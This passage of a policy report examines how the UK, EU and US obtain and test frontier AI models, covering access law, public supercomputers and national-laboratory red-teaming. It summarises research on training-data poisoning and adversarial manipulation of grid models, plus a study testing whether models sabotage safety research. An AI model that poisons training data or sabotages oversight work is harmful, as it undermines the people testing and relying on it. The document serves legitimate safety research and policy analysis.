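Theft of the weights is the more serious risk, and a government's computers are an obvious target. The weights should stay on the developer's servers, as Casper and colleagues suggested, unless a test requires a copy. The risk of theft also makes the EU's power to switch off logging harder to use safely, because the logs that reveal the test questions also help a developer notice a thief. A log that only the regulator or an independent third party could read would keep the questions from the developer and still help detect theft.

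Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, and the British committee describes them as outside the country's jurisdiction. The EU deals with this by regulating what companies sell in its market. A developer can avoid the law by staying out of that market, but it gives up hundreds of millions of potential users. Britain is a smaller market and would have less leverage, although Google DeepMind's presence in London helps.

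A government can overrule a company more easily than it can overrule another government. If the United States restricts exports of a model, a developer may be unable to obey a European order for its weights without breaking American law. AISI lost its early access for at least 17 days in a dispute that involved only a White House request. EU enforcement also causes diplomatic friction. McNeil (2026) notes in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that recent EU antitrust fines on American companies have irritated Trump. An access law can reduce the conflict, but not eliminate it, by accepting tests done in the United States or results from an American agency.

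Compulsion may also damage the goodwill that leads a developer's engineers to give testers quick, candid answers. This is the strongest argument for keeping voluntary agreements, but a government can keep them and still hold a legal power in reserve. Tax inspectors settle most questions by asking, partly because taxpayers know the inspectors can demand the records. The EU's experience is too short to show whether the same will happen with AI. OpenAI and Anthropic answered the formal requests after their voluntary documents had fallen short, but only the Commission knows how good the answers were.

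A right to test is also of little use without staff to exercise it. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported just before the powers took effect that the unit responsible for them had 36 staff. Three days later, the Commission announced 38 additional people for the AI Office, according to McNeil. The two figures may overlap. AISI, by comparison, has more than 100 technical staff.

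A staff of 36 could do more testing than the number suggests. If 12 of them did nothing but test models for 44 weeks a year, they would have 528 person-weeks, enough for about 29 tests like the earlier example, which took 18 person-weeks. Finding people with the right skills is harder, and building new tests would take much more time. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) mentions help from a panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford, whose work includes model testing. The AI Office can also use AISI's free software. But until the office completes an evaluation, outsiders cannot judge whether it has the capacity to do one well.

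### Clauses that a workable law needs

The EU's rules are the best starting point for other governments, because they cover the depth of access in detail. Their main gaps concern timing, payment and disputes with other states. A law that avoided the problems above would contain at least these clauses:

- *Models covered.* The law applies to any model above a threshold of training computation or measured ability, including versions with looser safeguards and models that the developer uses only internally. The regulator can update the threshold without a new law.
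- *Notice.* The developer tells the regulator when it expects a model to cross the threshold, and again at least 30 business days before release or wide internal use.
- *Depth.* The regulator can demand anything from API access to weights, records and interviews, with the safeguards on or off. It must explain why a lower level of access would not answer its question.
- *Time.* Testers get at least 20 business days with the version that the developer plans to release. The clock starts when the access works and restarts if the developer changes the model substantially.
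- *Security.* The weights stay on the developer's servers unless the regulator gives written reasons for moving them. An independent body keeps the logs, and the state compensates the developer if its testers cause a leak.
- *Payment.* The developer provides a fixed amount of computing for each test at cost, and the regulator pays for anything beyond that.
- *Results.* The developer can ask the regulator to remove dangerous details and trade secrets, but it can't edit the conclusions. A small group of legislators can read the full report in confidence.
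- *Refusal and delay.* A developer that refuses access pays a daily penalty linked to its turnover and may not release the model. If the regulator misses its own deadline, the developer can go ahead unless a court or minister extends it for a stated reason.
- *Other governments.* The regulator can accept an ally's test if it sees the methods and the full results. If foreign law blocks access, the developer must say so at once, and the regulator can keep the model off its own market until the two governments agree on a test.

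## Running tests on public supercomputers in the UK and the EU

A government that obtains a model's weights, by agreement or by law, needs GPUs to run them. Britain and the EU both own supercomputers with thousands of GPUs, which they built mainly for science and industry. Britain has promised AISI dedicated time on its machines, but the AI Act reserves none for the AI Office. For now, the machines are mostly useful for testing open-weight models and small experimental ones, because developers do not share the weights of the leading closed models.

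### Isambard-AI, Dawn and the twentyfold expansion

The AI Research Resource (AIRR) opened in July 2025 with two supercomputers. Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, each of which combines a GPU with an ordinary processor. Four chips make up a *node*, which is in effect a single computer. The University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer* says the project took less than two years from concept to operation, while machines of this size usually take three to five. Dawn, at the University of Cambridge, is smaller, with 1,024 Intel GPUs.

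The UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025) describes the two machines as the £300 million first phase of the AIRR. The government has promised to expand the resource twentyfold by 2030, but in April 2026 both machines still had the same number of chips as at launch, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

The first real addition came that June, when Cambridge launched Zenith. *UK Sovereign AI* (Hazell, 2026) reports that Dell built it with AMD chips for £36 million and that it has about six times Dawn's performance. In August the government added AMD to its list of AIRR partners, which already included Nvidia, Intel, Dell and HPE. The acknowledgements in *Placing the Control Plane* (2026) show that researchers were using Zenith alongside Isambard-AI by November.

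Most of the expansion depends on a £750 million machine that has not yet been built. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) plans to switch on the first part in early 2028 and the rest in the financial year 2029–30. At the end of July 2026, DSIT was still looking for a site, according to its *Expression of Interest* (2026). The budget includes £400 million for specialised chips, mainly for inference (running models that have already been trained). This suits testers well because they mostly run other people's models.

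The twentyfold target looks demanding. Isambard-AI can do about 21 × 10¹⁸ low-precision operations per second on 5 megawatts of power. If that is the baseline, the government needs about 400 × 10¹⁸ more operations per second. The new machine will draw 20 to 30 megawatts, so even at 30 it would have to do more than three times as much work per watt as Isambard-AI to reach the target alone. Counting operations at an even lower precision would make the target easier to reach on paper.

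Rented computers are meant to fill part of the gap. DSIT's *AIRR Expansion AI Cloud Compute* (2025) describes a contract worth up to £250 million, with a fixed baseline of cloud capacity and more on demand. DSIT hoped to start it in May 2026, but the service had not started by the end of July. The UK government's *Cloud access call* (2026) offered small and medium-sized businesses up to £400,000 in cloud credits per project, with applications open for one week in July. The call does not directly help AISI, but it may remove a few companies from the queue for Isambard-AI.

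### AISI's share of the machines

The UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap*, a policy paper from July 2025, promises "dedicated tracks" on the AIRR for AISI and for the Sovereign AI Unit, which backs British AI companies. AISI decides which of its projects get the time, so it doesn't need a scientific panel's approval to run a test. But the roadmap's description of these tracks gives no number of GPU-hours, so outsiders can't tell whether AISI has enough. techUK, a trade association, said the allocation plans needed more detail.

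AISI has used Isambard-AI since its pilot phase for work ranging from daily coding to large-scale training, according to the University of Bristol's *AI Minister takes the stage with global tech giants* (2026). AISI also gives other organisations time on the machine. Geodesic Research, a non-profit that studies how training shapes a model's behaviour, thanks AISI for access in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026).

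The clearest published example of AISI's own work on Isambard-AI is *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a joint study with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute that acknowledges the supercomputer. It found that a few hundred planted documents in the training data can be enough to corrupt a model, and that corrupting a larger model takes hardly any more. The researchers had to control the training data, which a tester with only API access cannot do.

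*Node to Node*, a podcast by the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing team that runs Isambard-AI, describes a second AISI study on the machine. The study appears to be *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), which has an AISI co-author. The researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and varied only what the training text said about AI. The ordinary model chose the harmful action in 45% of multiple-choice scenarios. When about 1% of the training text described AI systems behaving well, the rate fell to 9%. These were small models answering simple questions, so the size of the effect may not carry over to frontier models acting as agents.

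A third study probably doesn't belong on the list. AI Tech Connect, a website for software developers, claims that AISI used Isambard-AI to test whether models would sabotage safety research. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), the report on that test, does not mention Isambard-AI. The researchers tested three Claude models and GPT-5, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate the users and tools, and found no sabotage. All of these are closed models whose weights AISI did not hold, so at most Isambard-AI could have run the software around them, which does not require a supercomputer.

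The AI Security Institute (AISI) also hosts open-weight models on its own platform, according to its job advertisement *Software Engineer*, which asks for experience of AWS or another cloud. Little is public about its cloud spending. BEIS's *AI Safety Institute* (2023) records an early £30,000 contract with the British company Advai for 25 days of cloud hosting. AISI was a month old at the time, so the figure is no guide to its spending today.

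### EuroHPC, AI Factories and the AI Office

The EU buys supercomputers through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, a partnership with member states and several other countries. Its largest machine, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 GH200 chips, more than four times as many as Isambard-AI. Finland, Italy and Spain host other large systems. Universities, public bodies and companies can apply for time. Britain is a member of EuroHPC, so British researchers can apply too.

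The EU has also set up *AI Factories*, centres that give start-ups and researchers time on these supercomputers, along with data and technical help. *Status of UK AI Supercomputing* (Alam, 2025) notes that their purpose is to help Europe develop its own AI models. The planned *gigafactories*, also meant for building models, would be much larger, with around 100,000 advanced chips each, and the Commission has proposed a €20 billion fund for them. A gigafactory could run any test a regulator is likely to need on a tiny fraction of its chips, but only if someone reserves that fraction before companies take all the capacity.

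The AI Office could probably get time on EuroHPC supercomputers without a new law. The EU controls a share of the time on each machine in proportion to what it paid, and the partnership's board can grant special access to EU projects it considers strategic. Destination Earth, which simulates the planet's climate, gets access this way. The case for granting access to test models that the Commission regulates across the single market seems at least as strong.

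So far the Commission has put more effort into buying expertise. In 2025 it invited bids for contracts worth about €9 million in total to help the AI Office assess risks such as biological weapons, hacking and loss of control. Contractors can use their own computers or rent them, so the office can commission a test without having a cluster. But €9 million is about an eighth of what AISI receives in a year, and a contractor that rents GPUs has to charge the office for them.

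### What testers can do on a public machine

Testers who run an open-weight model on a supercomputer have nearly everything in the highest level of access that Charnock and colleagues described. They can examine the model's internals, but not the developer's records. They can also repeat a test months later on exactly the same model.

This work needs only a small part of Isambard-AI. The GPUs in three of its 1,362 nodes can hold a model with a trillion parameters at one byte each. Retraining every weight of that model would take about 42 nodes, or 3% of the machine. A training run like those of Tice and colleagues takes about 20,000 GPU-hours, so 256 GPUs can finish it in a little over three days.

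If AISI had a guaranteed 1% of Isambard-AI, it could keep four trillion-parameter models online all year or do about 24 of those training runs. The shortage of computing power is therefore much less of a problem for testing frontier models than for building them.

Access to models is a more serious constraint than computing power. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) argues that Britain can buy the capacity to evaluate models but can't, on its own, buy continuous access to American ones. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 after an American export order, British users lost access along with everyone else, and more GPUs in Bristol would not have helped. Researchers can use small models to study how a type of training changes behaviour, but not to find out whether the newest closed model can explain how to make a nerve agent.

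Testers would still have work to do if a developer gave them a model's weights. Google runs Gemini on chips it designed, while the AIRR has chips from three other manufacturers. Moving a model to different hardware can take weeks of engineering, and if its test scores then drop, testers have to find out whether the move was the cause. They would also need the developer's software for running the model efficiently. In the EU, the AI Office can ask for access to the computers that already run the model, which would often be quicker than moving it.

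### Queues, shared users and ageing chips

Most supercomputers use a *batch queue*. A user submits a job, says how many nodes it needs and for how long, and waits until enough nodes are free. This works well for training a model, which can start at any hour and run unattended. It works badly for agent tests, because the model has to answer each request within seconds, for hours or days, while the agent's tools run on other computers. If the job reaches its time limit in the middle of an attempt, the model shuts down and the attempt is spoiled. If the agent spends ten minutes waiting for a program to finish, the GPUs may sit idle while other users queue for them.

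Isambard-AI's designers anticipated this problem, and *Isambard-AI* (2024) says most users would work through web-based, interactive tools like those that clouds offer. Two years later, its director, Simon McIntosh-Smith, said on the podcast that a service for running models on request existed "in sort of prototype form" and would open quite soon. Doubleword, a start-up, has reported loading models on the machine 70 times faster than other providers and running them at 90–95% lower cost, according to Hazell, who works for the centre. If the reported speedup also applies to the largest models, testers could release their GPUs between sessions without losing half an hour at the start of each one.

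About 4,000 people on 1,000 projects had used Isambard-AI by mid-2026. McIntosh-Smith said it was "full all the time" and that applicants asked for far more time than was available. A climate scientist can wait two weeks for a slot, but AISI sometimes has a new model for less than a week. Permanently reserving nodes for AISI would solve this, but some would sit idle between tests. It would be better to let scientists use AISI's nodes on the condition that their jobs save their progress and stop when a test begins. The UK government already says the AIRR should respond quickly to urgent needs, including security scenarios.

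Sharing a supercomputer is also a security problem, because every user account is a possible way in. According to McIntosh-Smith, flaws that could let an intruder into a supercomputer used to come up very rarely and now appear almost weekly, because AI is good at finding old bugs. *Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design for AI and HPC* (2024) noted that Isambard-AI had to serve open research while meeting the stricter access and cybersecurity rules that AISI's work required.

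AISI requires its staff to pass a basic government background check and strongly prefers people who are also eligible for a counter-terrorism check. The thousands of academic and commercial users of public supercomputers do not all go through the same process. For the new AIRR machine, DSIT is asking hosts to hold two general security certificates or have a credible plan to get them by December 2028, when the first part of the machine should have been running for most of a year. Neither certificate permits work on classified material, so tests that contain real weapons knowledge will have to run somewhere else.

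The age of the chips is a smaller problem. The first 168 GH200 chips arrived in Bristol by March 2024, and by mid-2026 the centre was one year into what McIntosh-Smith calls its "five-year mission". DSIT told an MP in June that it has no central record of when its partners bought the chips, according to the UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Older chips can still run new models, but each model needs more GPUs and runs at fewer tokens per second. Older chips also lack hardware for the 4-bit arithmetic that some newer models use to save memory. A test with a fixed token limit mostly just takes longer on them, but a test limited to a fixed number of days can end up with fewer attempts and a lower score.

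The rules for allocating time favour science and industry. In summer 2026, researchers and companies could apply for between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU-hours each on Isambard-AI for work in fields such as nuclear fusion and medicine, according to ELIXIR-UK's *Access compute resource for AI x engineering biology research*. The UK government has also offered up to 1 million GPU-hours to each start-up backed by the Sovereign AI Unit. Isambard-AI has fewer than 48 million GPU-hours in a year, so 48 such start-ups could fill it if each used the full amount. A minister who wants growth will find it easier to defend giving time to these start-ups than keeping nodes idle until there is a new model to test, which is a good reason to set AISI's share in writing as a number.

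### Owning, reserving or renting

Owning Isambard-AI costs less than renting GPUs at Amazon's London price if its GPUs are busy more than about 35% of the time. Alam puts the total investment in the machine at more than £300 million over five years. Its GPUs can supply about 239 million GPU-hours in that time, at roughly £1.26 each. Amazon charges $4.72 an hour for an H100 in London, or about £3.63 at $1.30 to the pound. A large customer could negotiate a lower cloud price, which would raise the 35% threshold.

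DSIT's cloud contract is worth about £214 million excluding VAT over nearly four years. By the same arithmetic, that might buy only about 1,700 GPUs running continuously at Amazon's London price, less than a third of the number in Isambard-AI. However, the cloud supplier could replace old chips with new ones during the contract.

A cluster that only AISI used would be much smaller. At Isambard-AI's cost per GPU, 128 GPUs would cost about £7 million over five years, or £1.4 million a year. A small buyer would probably pay more for each chip, and a secure building and specialist staff would add to the cost. But even at three times the price, the cluster would take only about 6% of AISI's annual budget, and it could hold ten models of a trillion parameters each at the same time.

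| | Dedicated cluster | Reserved share of a public machine | Rented cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per GPU-hour | About £1.26 at Isambard-AI's scale and full use, more for a small cluster | About £1.26, usually from another budget | About £3.63 at Amazon's London price |
| Time until testers can start | One to several years | Hours, if other users must make way | Minutes to days once a contract exists |
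| Who else is on the machine? | Nobody | Thousands of researchers and companies | Other customers |
| Who can cut testers off? | The government itself | The department or the university that runs it | The cloud company, or its home government |
| Best suited to | Closed weights and sensitive tests | Open-weight models and training experiments | Practice networks and sudden peaks in demand |

Renting cloud computing power is the fastest option for a body that already has an account, but the largest cloud companies have an interest in the results. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, and Google and Microsoft build frontier models themselves. Their contracts forbid them to look at customers' data, and there is no evidence that they have looked at a government's tests. Still, a regulator that may fine Google should be cautious about storing its test questions on Google's servers. Smaller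 cloud companies avoid this conflict, though many of them depend on the big developers as customers.

Owning the machines does not make the UK fully independent, because all five of the AIRR's hardware partners are American, and they supply the chips, repairs and software updates. But once an open-weight model is stored on a British disk, neither its developer nor a foreign government can switch it off remotely.

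AISI needs some of all three. It already has its own platform, cloud skills and a claim on Isambard-AI, so the most useful additions would be a published minimum number of GPU-hours and a small, secure cluster ready for when a developer agrees to hand over weights. The AI Office has less in place. Rented GPUs would be enough for its first tests of open-weight models, and special access to a EuroHPC machine could replace them once it tests regularly. It should arrange a secure cluster before it first demands a closed model's weights, because it couldn't protect them without one.

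## Using national laboratories as testing partners

The US Department of Energy's national laboratories already have computers that can hold a closed AI model and secret information about weapons at the same time. Three of the laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) work on nuclear weapons for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department that maintains the American arsenal. A civilian testing body such as CAISI can borrow these computers and the people who use them, but the laboratories are also customers and research partners of the companies whose models they test.

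### What the laboratories can add

Testers need classified information to judge a model's answer about building a nuclear weapon, and confirming that the answer is right would reveal some of that information. The questions, answers and scores therefore have to stay on classified computers, where only people with security clearances can see them.

The Department of Energy, through NNSA, leads the government's tests of frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk, according to the department's *AI*. It also coordinates assessments of chemical and biological threats across the government.

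In 2024 the national laboratories ran four of the ten fastest computers in the world, but speed is the least important of their advantages for testing, since a few dozen GPUs are enough for most tests of a trillion-parameter model. Permission to process classified information on those computers is much harder to get elsewhere than the computing power.

### The 2024 memorandum

In August 2024 the Energy and Commerce departments completed an agreement on how to divide this work. The Department of Energy's *Memorandum of Understanding* covers both open and closed frontier models and assigns the tests by subject and by secrecy:

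| Risk | Unclassified tests | Classified tests |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and radiological | Energy leads | Energy leads |
| Chemical and biological | Commerce leads, Energy also tests | Energy tests |
| Hacking, autonomy and loss of control | Commerce leads | Not assigned |

Executive Order 14409 later filled part of the gap in the last row by giving the NSA a leading role in classified hacking tests.

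Commerce also leads negotiations with developers for access to their models, on behalf of both departments. A developer therefore doesn't have to bargain with two agencies, and a laboratory's access may depend on CAISI's relationship with the company. In return, the Department of Energy tells Commerce which testbeds are available, including supercomputers and classified cloud systems. Commerce staff can learn classified results only if they have the right clearance and a need to know.

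The memorandum between the Departments of Energy and Commerce makes weak promises. It creates no legal obligations, and either department can leave with 30 days' notice. Energy agreed to make its "best effort within existing processes" when Commerce asks for computing time, so a test may have to wait behind the laboratories' own work. Each department pays its own costs.

If neither department withdraws, the memorandum lasts until August 2029. It cites President Biden's 2023 executive order as background, but the departments signed it under older laws, so Trump's revocation of that order did not end it. However, one of the two officials who were supposed to coordinate the work was the director of the US AI Safety Institute, which now has a different name and different priorities.

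### The TRAINS Taskforce

Three months after the memorandum, the US AI Safety Institute set up a wider group called Testing Risks of AI for National Security, or TRAINS. Its first members came from ten DOE laboratories, the Defense Department, the NSA, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. They agreed to develop tests together and run joint exercises in which experts try to make a model do something dangerous. This work covers subjects ranging from nuclear and biological security to conventional military capabilities.

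One taskforce member, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), sent Jessica Baweja, an applied research psychologist, and its head of generative AI work. Baweja told PNNL (2024) that the taskforce would let safety experts evaluate models before developers release them. Psychology is relevant because many of the risks depend on what a person can do with a model's help.

TRAINS continued after the change of president. CAISI took it over in 2025, and by May 2026 TRAINS had participants from more than ten agencies. It was also due to test the models that developers had just agreed to share with CAISI, focusing on hacking, biological security and chemical weapons, according to *US to evaluate upcoming models*.

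TRAINS seems to be a way for agencies to lend each other experts, and NIST's announcement mentions no budget or permanent staff. That may be enough for an occasional joint exercise, but it would be an unreliable way to test every major model on a fixed schedule, because each expert also has a job at their own agency.

### Testing Claude for nuclear knowledge

In the department's best-documented test, NNSA began *red-teaming* Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. Its experts tried to get dangerous answers out of the model to learn whether people could misuse it for purposes such as developing a nuclear weapon. Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used a frontier model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*. Amazon's cloud business, which already worked with Anthropic, helped prepare Claude for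 government use.

NNSA later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a pilot that ran until February 2025. Customers had had access to the model since June 2024, so a bad result would have come too late to affect its release.

Anthropic did not disclose what the tests found, so the public doesn't know whether either model could give useful help with a nuclear weapon, or how close it came.

After a year of red-teaming, NNSA wrote a list of signs that a conversation about nuclear technology might be dangerous. It kept the list's level of secrecy low enough to share with people without clearances, and Anthropic's engineers used the list to build a *classifier*, a program that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless ones.

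Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* explains how the company and NNSA tested the classifier without exchanging secrets or users' private conversations. Anthropic used example prompts from NNSA to generate hundreds of artificial ones, both harmful and harmless, and ran them through the classifier. NNSA checked the results against the correct labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier, and they repeated the process.

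In preliminary tests the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms. Overall, it labelled 96.2% of the prompts correctly.

The classifier's only errors were the 5.2% of harmful prompts it missed, which made up 3.8% of all prompts, so about 73% of the prompts were harmful (3.8 ÷ 5.2 = 0.73). The validation used more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. If it used exactly 300, about 219 were harmful, of which the classifier missed 11, and 81 were harmless.

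Real conversations are very different from the test, because hardly anyone who asks Claude about nuclear physics is building a bomb. The classifier raised no false alarms on 81 harmless prompts, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3.6%, at 95% confidence. If there were 100,000 harmless conversations about nuclear subjects and ten dangerous ones, the classifier would probably catch nine or ten of the dangerous ones, but it might also flag up to 3,600 harmless ones that someone would have to review.

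The classifier raised some false alarms when Anthropic tried it on a share of real conversations. News from the Middle East led people to ask about nuclear weapons, and the classifier wrongly flagged some of their questions. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified them as talk about current events. Anthropic gave no figure for how often this happened.

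The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who were being deliberately alarming and didn't know it was running. This is better evidence than the results on artificial prompts, since the testers hadn't written theirs to test the classifier. But someone who really wanted a weapon would probably try to sound like a student or an engineer.

Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a background in nuclear safety and calls Anthropic's promise "security theater". In the 

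In *Anthropic Has a Plan*, Khlaaf argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never saw any nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect.

The objection has some merit, because Anthropic trains Claude mostly on public material. But a model might help a user by explaining scattered public sources, correcting the user's mistakes or working out something that was not in its training data. NNSA's tests could show whether Claude does this, but the results are secret, so outsiders cannot settle the argument.

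Other governments could copy the method without seeing the findings. Experts with security clearances test the model in secret, then write down as much as they safely can for the engineers who have to fix the model.

### Mjölnir and Stormbreaker

In 2026 Lawrence Livermore and the Department of Energy's cybersecurity office opened two testbeds for AI in the energy sector, neither of which deals with weapons. Both test whether AI is safe to use in running a power grid. One of them, Stormbreaker, also tests whether an attacker could use AI against a grid.

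The Mjölnir testbed launched first, in April. Users upload a model that helps with grid management, planning or other energy operations, then run attacks that try to manipulate its behaviour or extract private information. For example, an attacker might alter a few sensor readings so that the model underestimates future electricity demand. The results show how likely the model is to behave unsafely or leak data, and how it performs when something else has failed. A utility choosing between two models can see which is more robust and by how much, according to the Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026).

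Stormbreaker, which tests language models and agents, followed in July. The Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) argues that an ordinary benchmark changes only the model, so it can fail to show how a system will perform in a changing workplace. Stormbreaker also lets users vary the instructions, prompts, tools and target environment. Three sets of instructions, two sets of tools and four simulated power systems would give 24 combinations to compare for each model.

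Its second method, *limit discovery*, makes a task progressively harder until the model fails. For example, an agent might defend a network with one compromised machine, then five, then twenty. Knowing where it fails is more useful than a single pass-or-fail result, especially if testers repeat the test on the next model.

| | Mjölnir | Stormbreaker |
|---|---|---|
| What goes in | AI models for energy operations, planning and grid management | Language models and agents, with their instructions and tools |
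| What the tests do | Try to manipulate the model or extract private data | Vary the set-up, or make a task harder until the model fails |
| What comes out | Measures of robustness and data leakage that users can compare | How each change affects the model, and where it breaks down |
| Who can use it | Utilities, grid operators, suppliers, laboratories and other qualified organisations | Utilities, grid operators, suppliers, laboratories and other organisations |

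Mjölnir is a poor fit for closed frontier models because their developers are unlikely to upload the weights. Stormbreaker is more useful to a body like CAISI because it covers the equipment that controls physical machinery, where a successful attack could cut off electricity, while The Last Ones imitates a company's computers. The department's announcement gives no results for any named model, so it is too early to say how well Stormbreaker predicts what happens on a real grid.

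### Laboratories as customers of the developers

In August 2025 Los Alamos began running OpenAI's latest reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer with 2,560 GH200 chips, about half as many as Isambard-AI. The laboratory had moved Venado to a classified network earlier that year and shares it with researchers from Livermore and Sandia. According to NNSA (2025), they planned to use it to study how plutonium ages, among other things. By August, staff across the national laboratories were already using OpenAI's models regularly for hundreds of applications.

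Venado shows that a developer will put a closed model on a government's classified machine under the right terms, which a classified test of a model's weapons-related capabilities would require. But NNSA described the arrangement as a way to speed up research, and its announcement doesn't mention any right to examine the weights or retrain the models. A government would have to negotiate those rights separately.

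The partnership also gives Los Alamos a stake in the test results. If its testers found a serious flaw in an OpenAI model, the laboratory might have to stop using a tool that many of its projects depend on. The laboratory had already worked with OpenAI on safety and helped to assess the models' reasoning, so some of its staff may be judging models from a company they also work with.

National policy pushes the laboratories closer to the AI industry. The Genesis Mission, a Trump administration programme to speed up science with AI, has offered $293 million in competitive funding for 26 scientific and technical challenges, including the cybersecurity of AI tools. Mjölnir is part of the programme. Congress also gave the Department of Energy $150 million to have its laboratories build AI models with industry, according to *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, an analysis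 from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The department has a reason to avoid bad news about its partners if it has promised results from these partnerships.

There is no public evidence that a laboratory has softened a finding for a developer. The laboratories get most of their money from the government, so they are harder for a company to pressure than a small private evaluator is. People who use a model every day may also notice faults that an outside tester would miss. But when the results are classified, outsiders cannot check whether a finding was softened, so the agency that commissions the test has to address the conflict of interest beforehand.

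Political pressure is easier to document. PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* reports that in February 2026 Trump ordered most federal agencies to stop using the company's technology immediately. Anthropic had refused to drop its limits on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. At the time, Claude was available throughout Lawrence Livermore, which has nearly 10,000 staff, and at Lawrence Berkeley, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026).

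An NNSA spokesperson said the department was reviewing "all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology" (Salem, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, 2026). The review could include work on testing models for nuclear risks as well as office chatbots. A government that stops buying a model still needs to know whether it can help someone build a bomb, because others can still use it.

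It is unclear whether the nuclear tests continued. The contents list of Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 includes chemical and biological tests but no section on nuclear weapons. NNSA may have continued its work in secret, so the omission is only weak evidence that the work stopped.

### Security risks of working together

CSIS's main worry is that partnerships give hackers more ways in. Data moves between laboratories, cloud companies and developers, and some protect it better than others. An attacker can avoid a well-guarded weapons laboratory and steal from a partner instead. CSIS cites Silk Typhoon, a hacking group linked to China, which has used stolen API keys and compromised cloud accounts to reach sensitive data.

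The laboratories keep their nuclear weapons systems on closed networks with no connection to the internet. But a lot of research, often including AI projects, takes place on less restricted systems. A thief looking for a company's model there could come across information related to nuclear work, or the reverse.

CSIS also warns of escalation. If Chinese hackers broke into a laboratory to steal model weights, American officials might mistake the theft for preparation for an attack on the nuclear arsenal and respond far more harshly than they would to ordinary industrial espionage. Fear of that response might deter some hackers. The risk is plausible, but CSIS gives no example of such a misunderstanding.

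CSIS wrote about scientific partnerships, but the same problem is more acute in testing. A test of an unreleased model's nuclear knowledge puts the model, the secret questions and the correct answers in one place. The safest course is to run the test on a closed network and keep it separate from the laboratory's commercial AI projects.

CSIS recommends renewing the law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats with the government, and officially treating frontier AI as critical infrastructure. It also recommends strict identity checks for the American Science Cloud, a proposed system for sharing laboratory data, and keeping the most sensitive data inside the laboratories. Keeping that data inside would help testers most directly, since a leaked set of test questions is hard to replace.

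### A proposal to separate the tester from the judge

Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the NSA helps set the secret benchmark for hacking ability and decides which models meet it. In October 2026, Mingyan (Iris) Liu proposed an outside check in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*. Liu argues that nobody outside the process has the knowledge and access to catch a mistake, such as the NSA delaying a harmless model or missing a dangerous one.

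Liu wants the Defense Department to give the testing to federally funded research and development centres, which are usually run by universities or non-profits. Most DOE laboratories have the same status, but the four centres Liu names work for the Defense Department: MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, a MITRE security centre and a computing centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses. All four have experience with classified work, and their contracts limit what they can do for anyone else, so they can't come to depend on developers for income.

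The process would work like this:

1. The agencies named in the order write the classified benchmark.
2. A developer volunteers a model, the Defense Department assigns the test to a centre, and the developer gives that centre access.
3. The centre runs the test in an isolated environment and keeps complete logs.
4. It sends the government a classified report on whether the model exceeds the threshold, falls short of it or remains undetermined.
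5. The director of the NSA makes the final decision.

Liu borrows the idea from FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services, in which independent assessors examine a service and government officials decide whether to accept the risk.

In the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026), Liu estimates a budget of $30–75 million for the first year and $20–50 million a year after that. The centres would start with 15 to 30 evaluations a year and need 38 to 58 full-time staff: 20 to 30 to run the tests, 12 to 18 to build secure systems and 6 to 10 to write the reports. Liu calls the staffing figures very general and hypothetical, and suggests a one-year pilot if the full sum is not available.

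If the low ends of these ranges go together, and so do the high ends, each evaluation would cost about $1.3–1.7 million in a normal year. That is 15 to 20 times the cost of the $84,762 test in the earlier example, which excluded secure buildings, new tests and cleared staff. It is also large relative to CAISI's $11 million budget. Liu rejects CAISI partly because it has too little money, but Congress could give CAISI the money instead. Liu's other reason, that the order keeps authority with national security agencies, is harder to address.

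The 30-day limit also creates a staffing problem. Liu's figures imply that each evaluation takes at least one person-year of work, which would require about 12 testers to finish in a month. A team of 20 to 30 could handle two models at a time. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released five notable models in just over three weeks. Some of them may not have needed this review, but a few would have been enough to create a queue.

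The proposal would make the NSA's decisions easier to check, but only up to a point. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which would fund the centres and receive their reports, so the centres and the NSA would still answer to the same department. Liu concedes that the centres are not perfectly insulated. The centres would also measure models against a benchmark written by others. If the benchmark left out an important kind of attack, a centre could run its tests perfectly and still clear a dangerous model. And since the reports would be classified, the public would learn little more than it does now.

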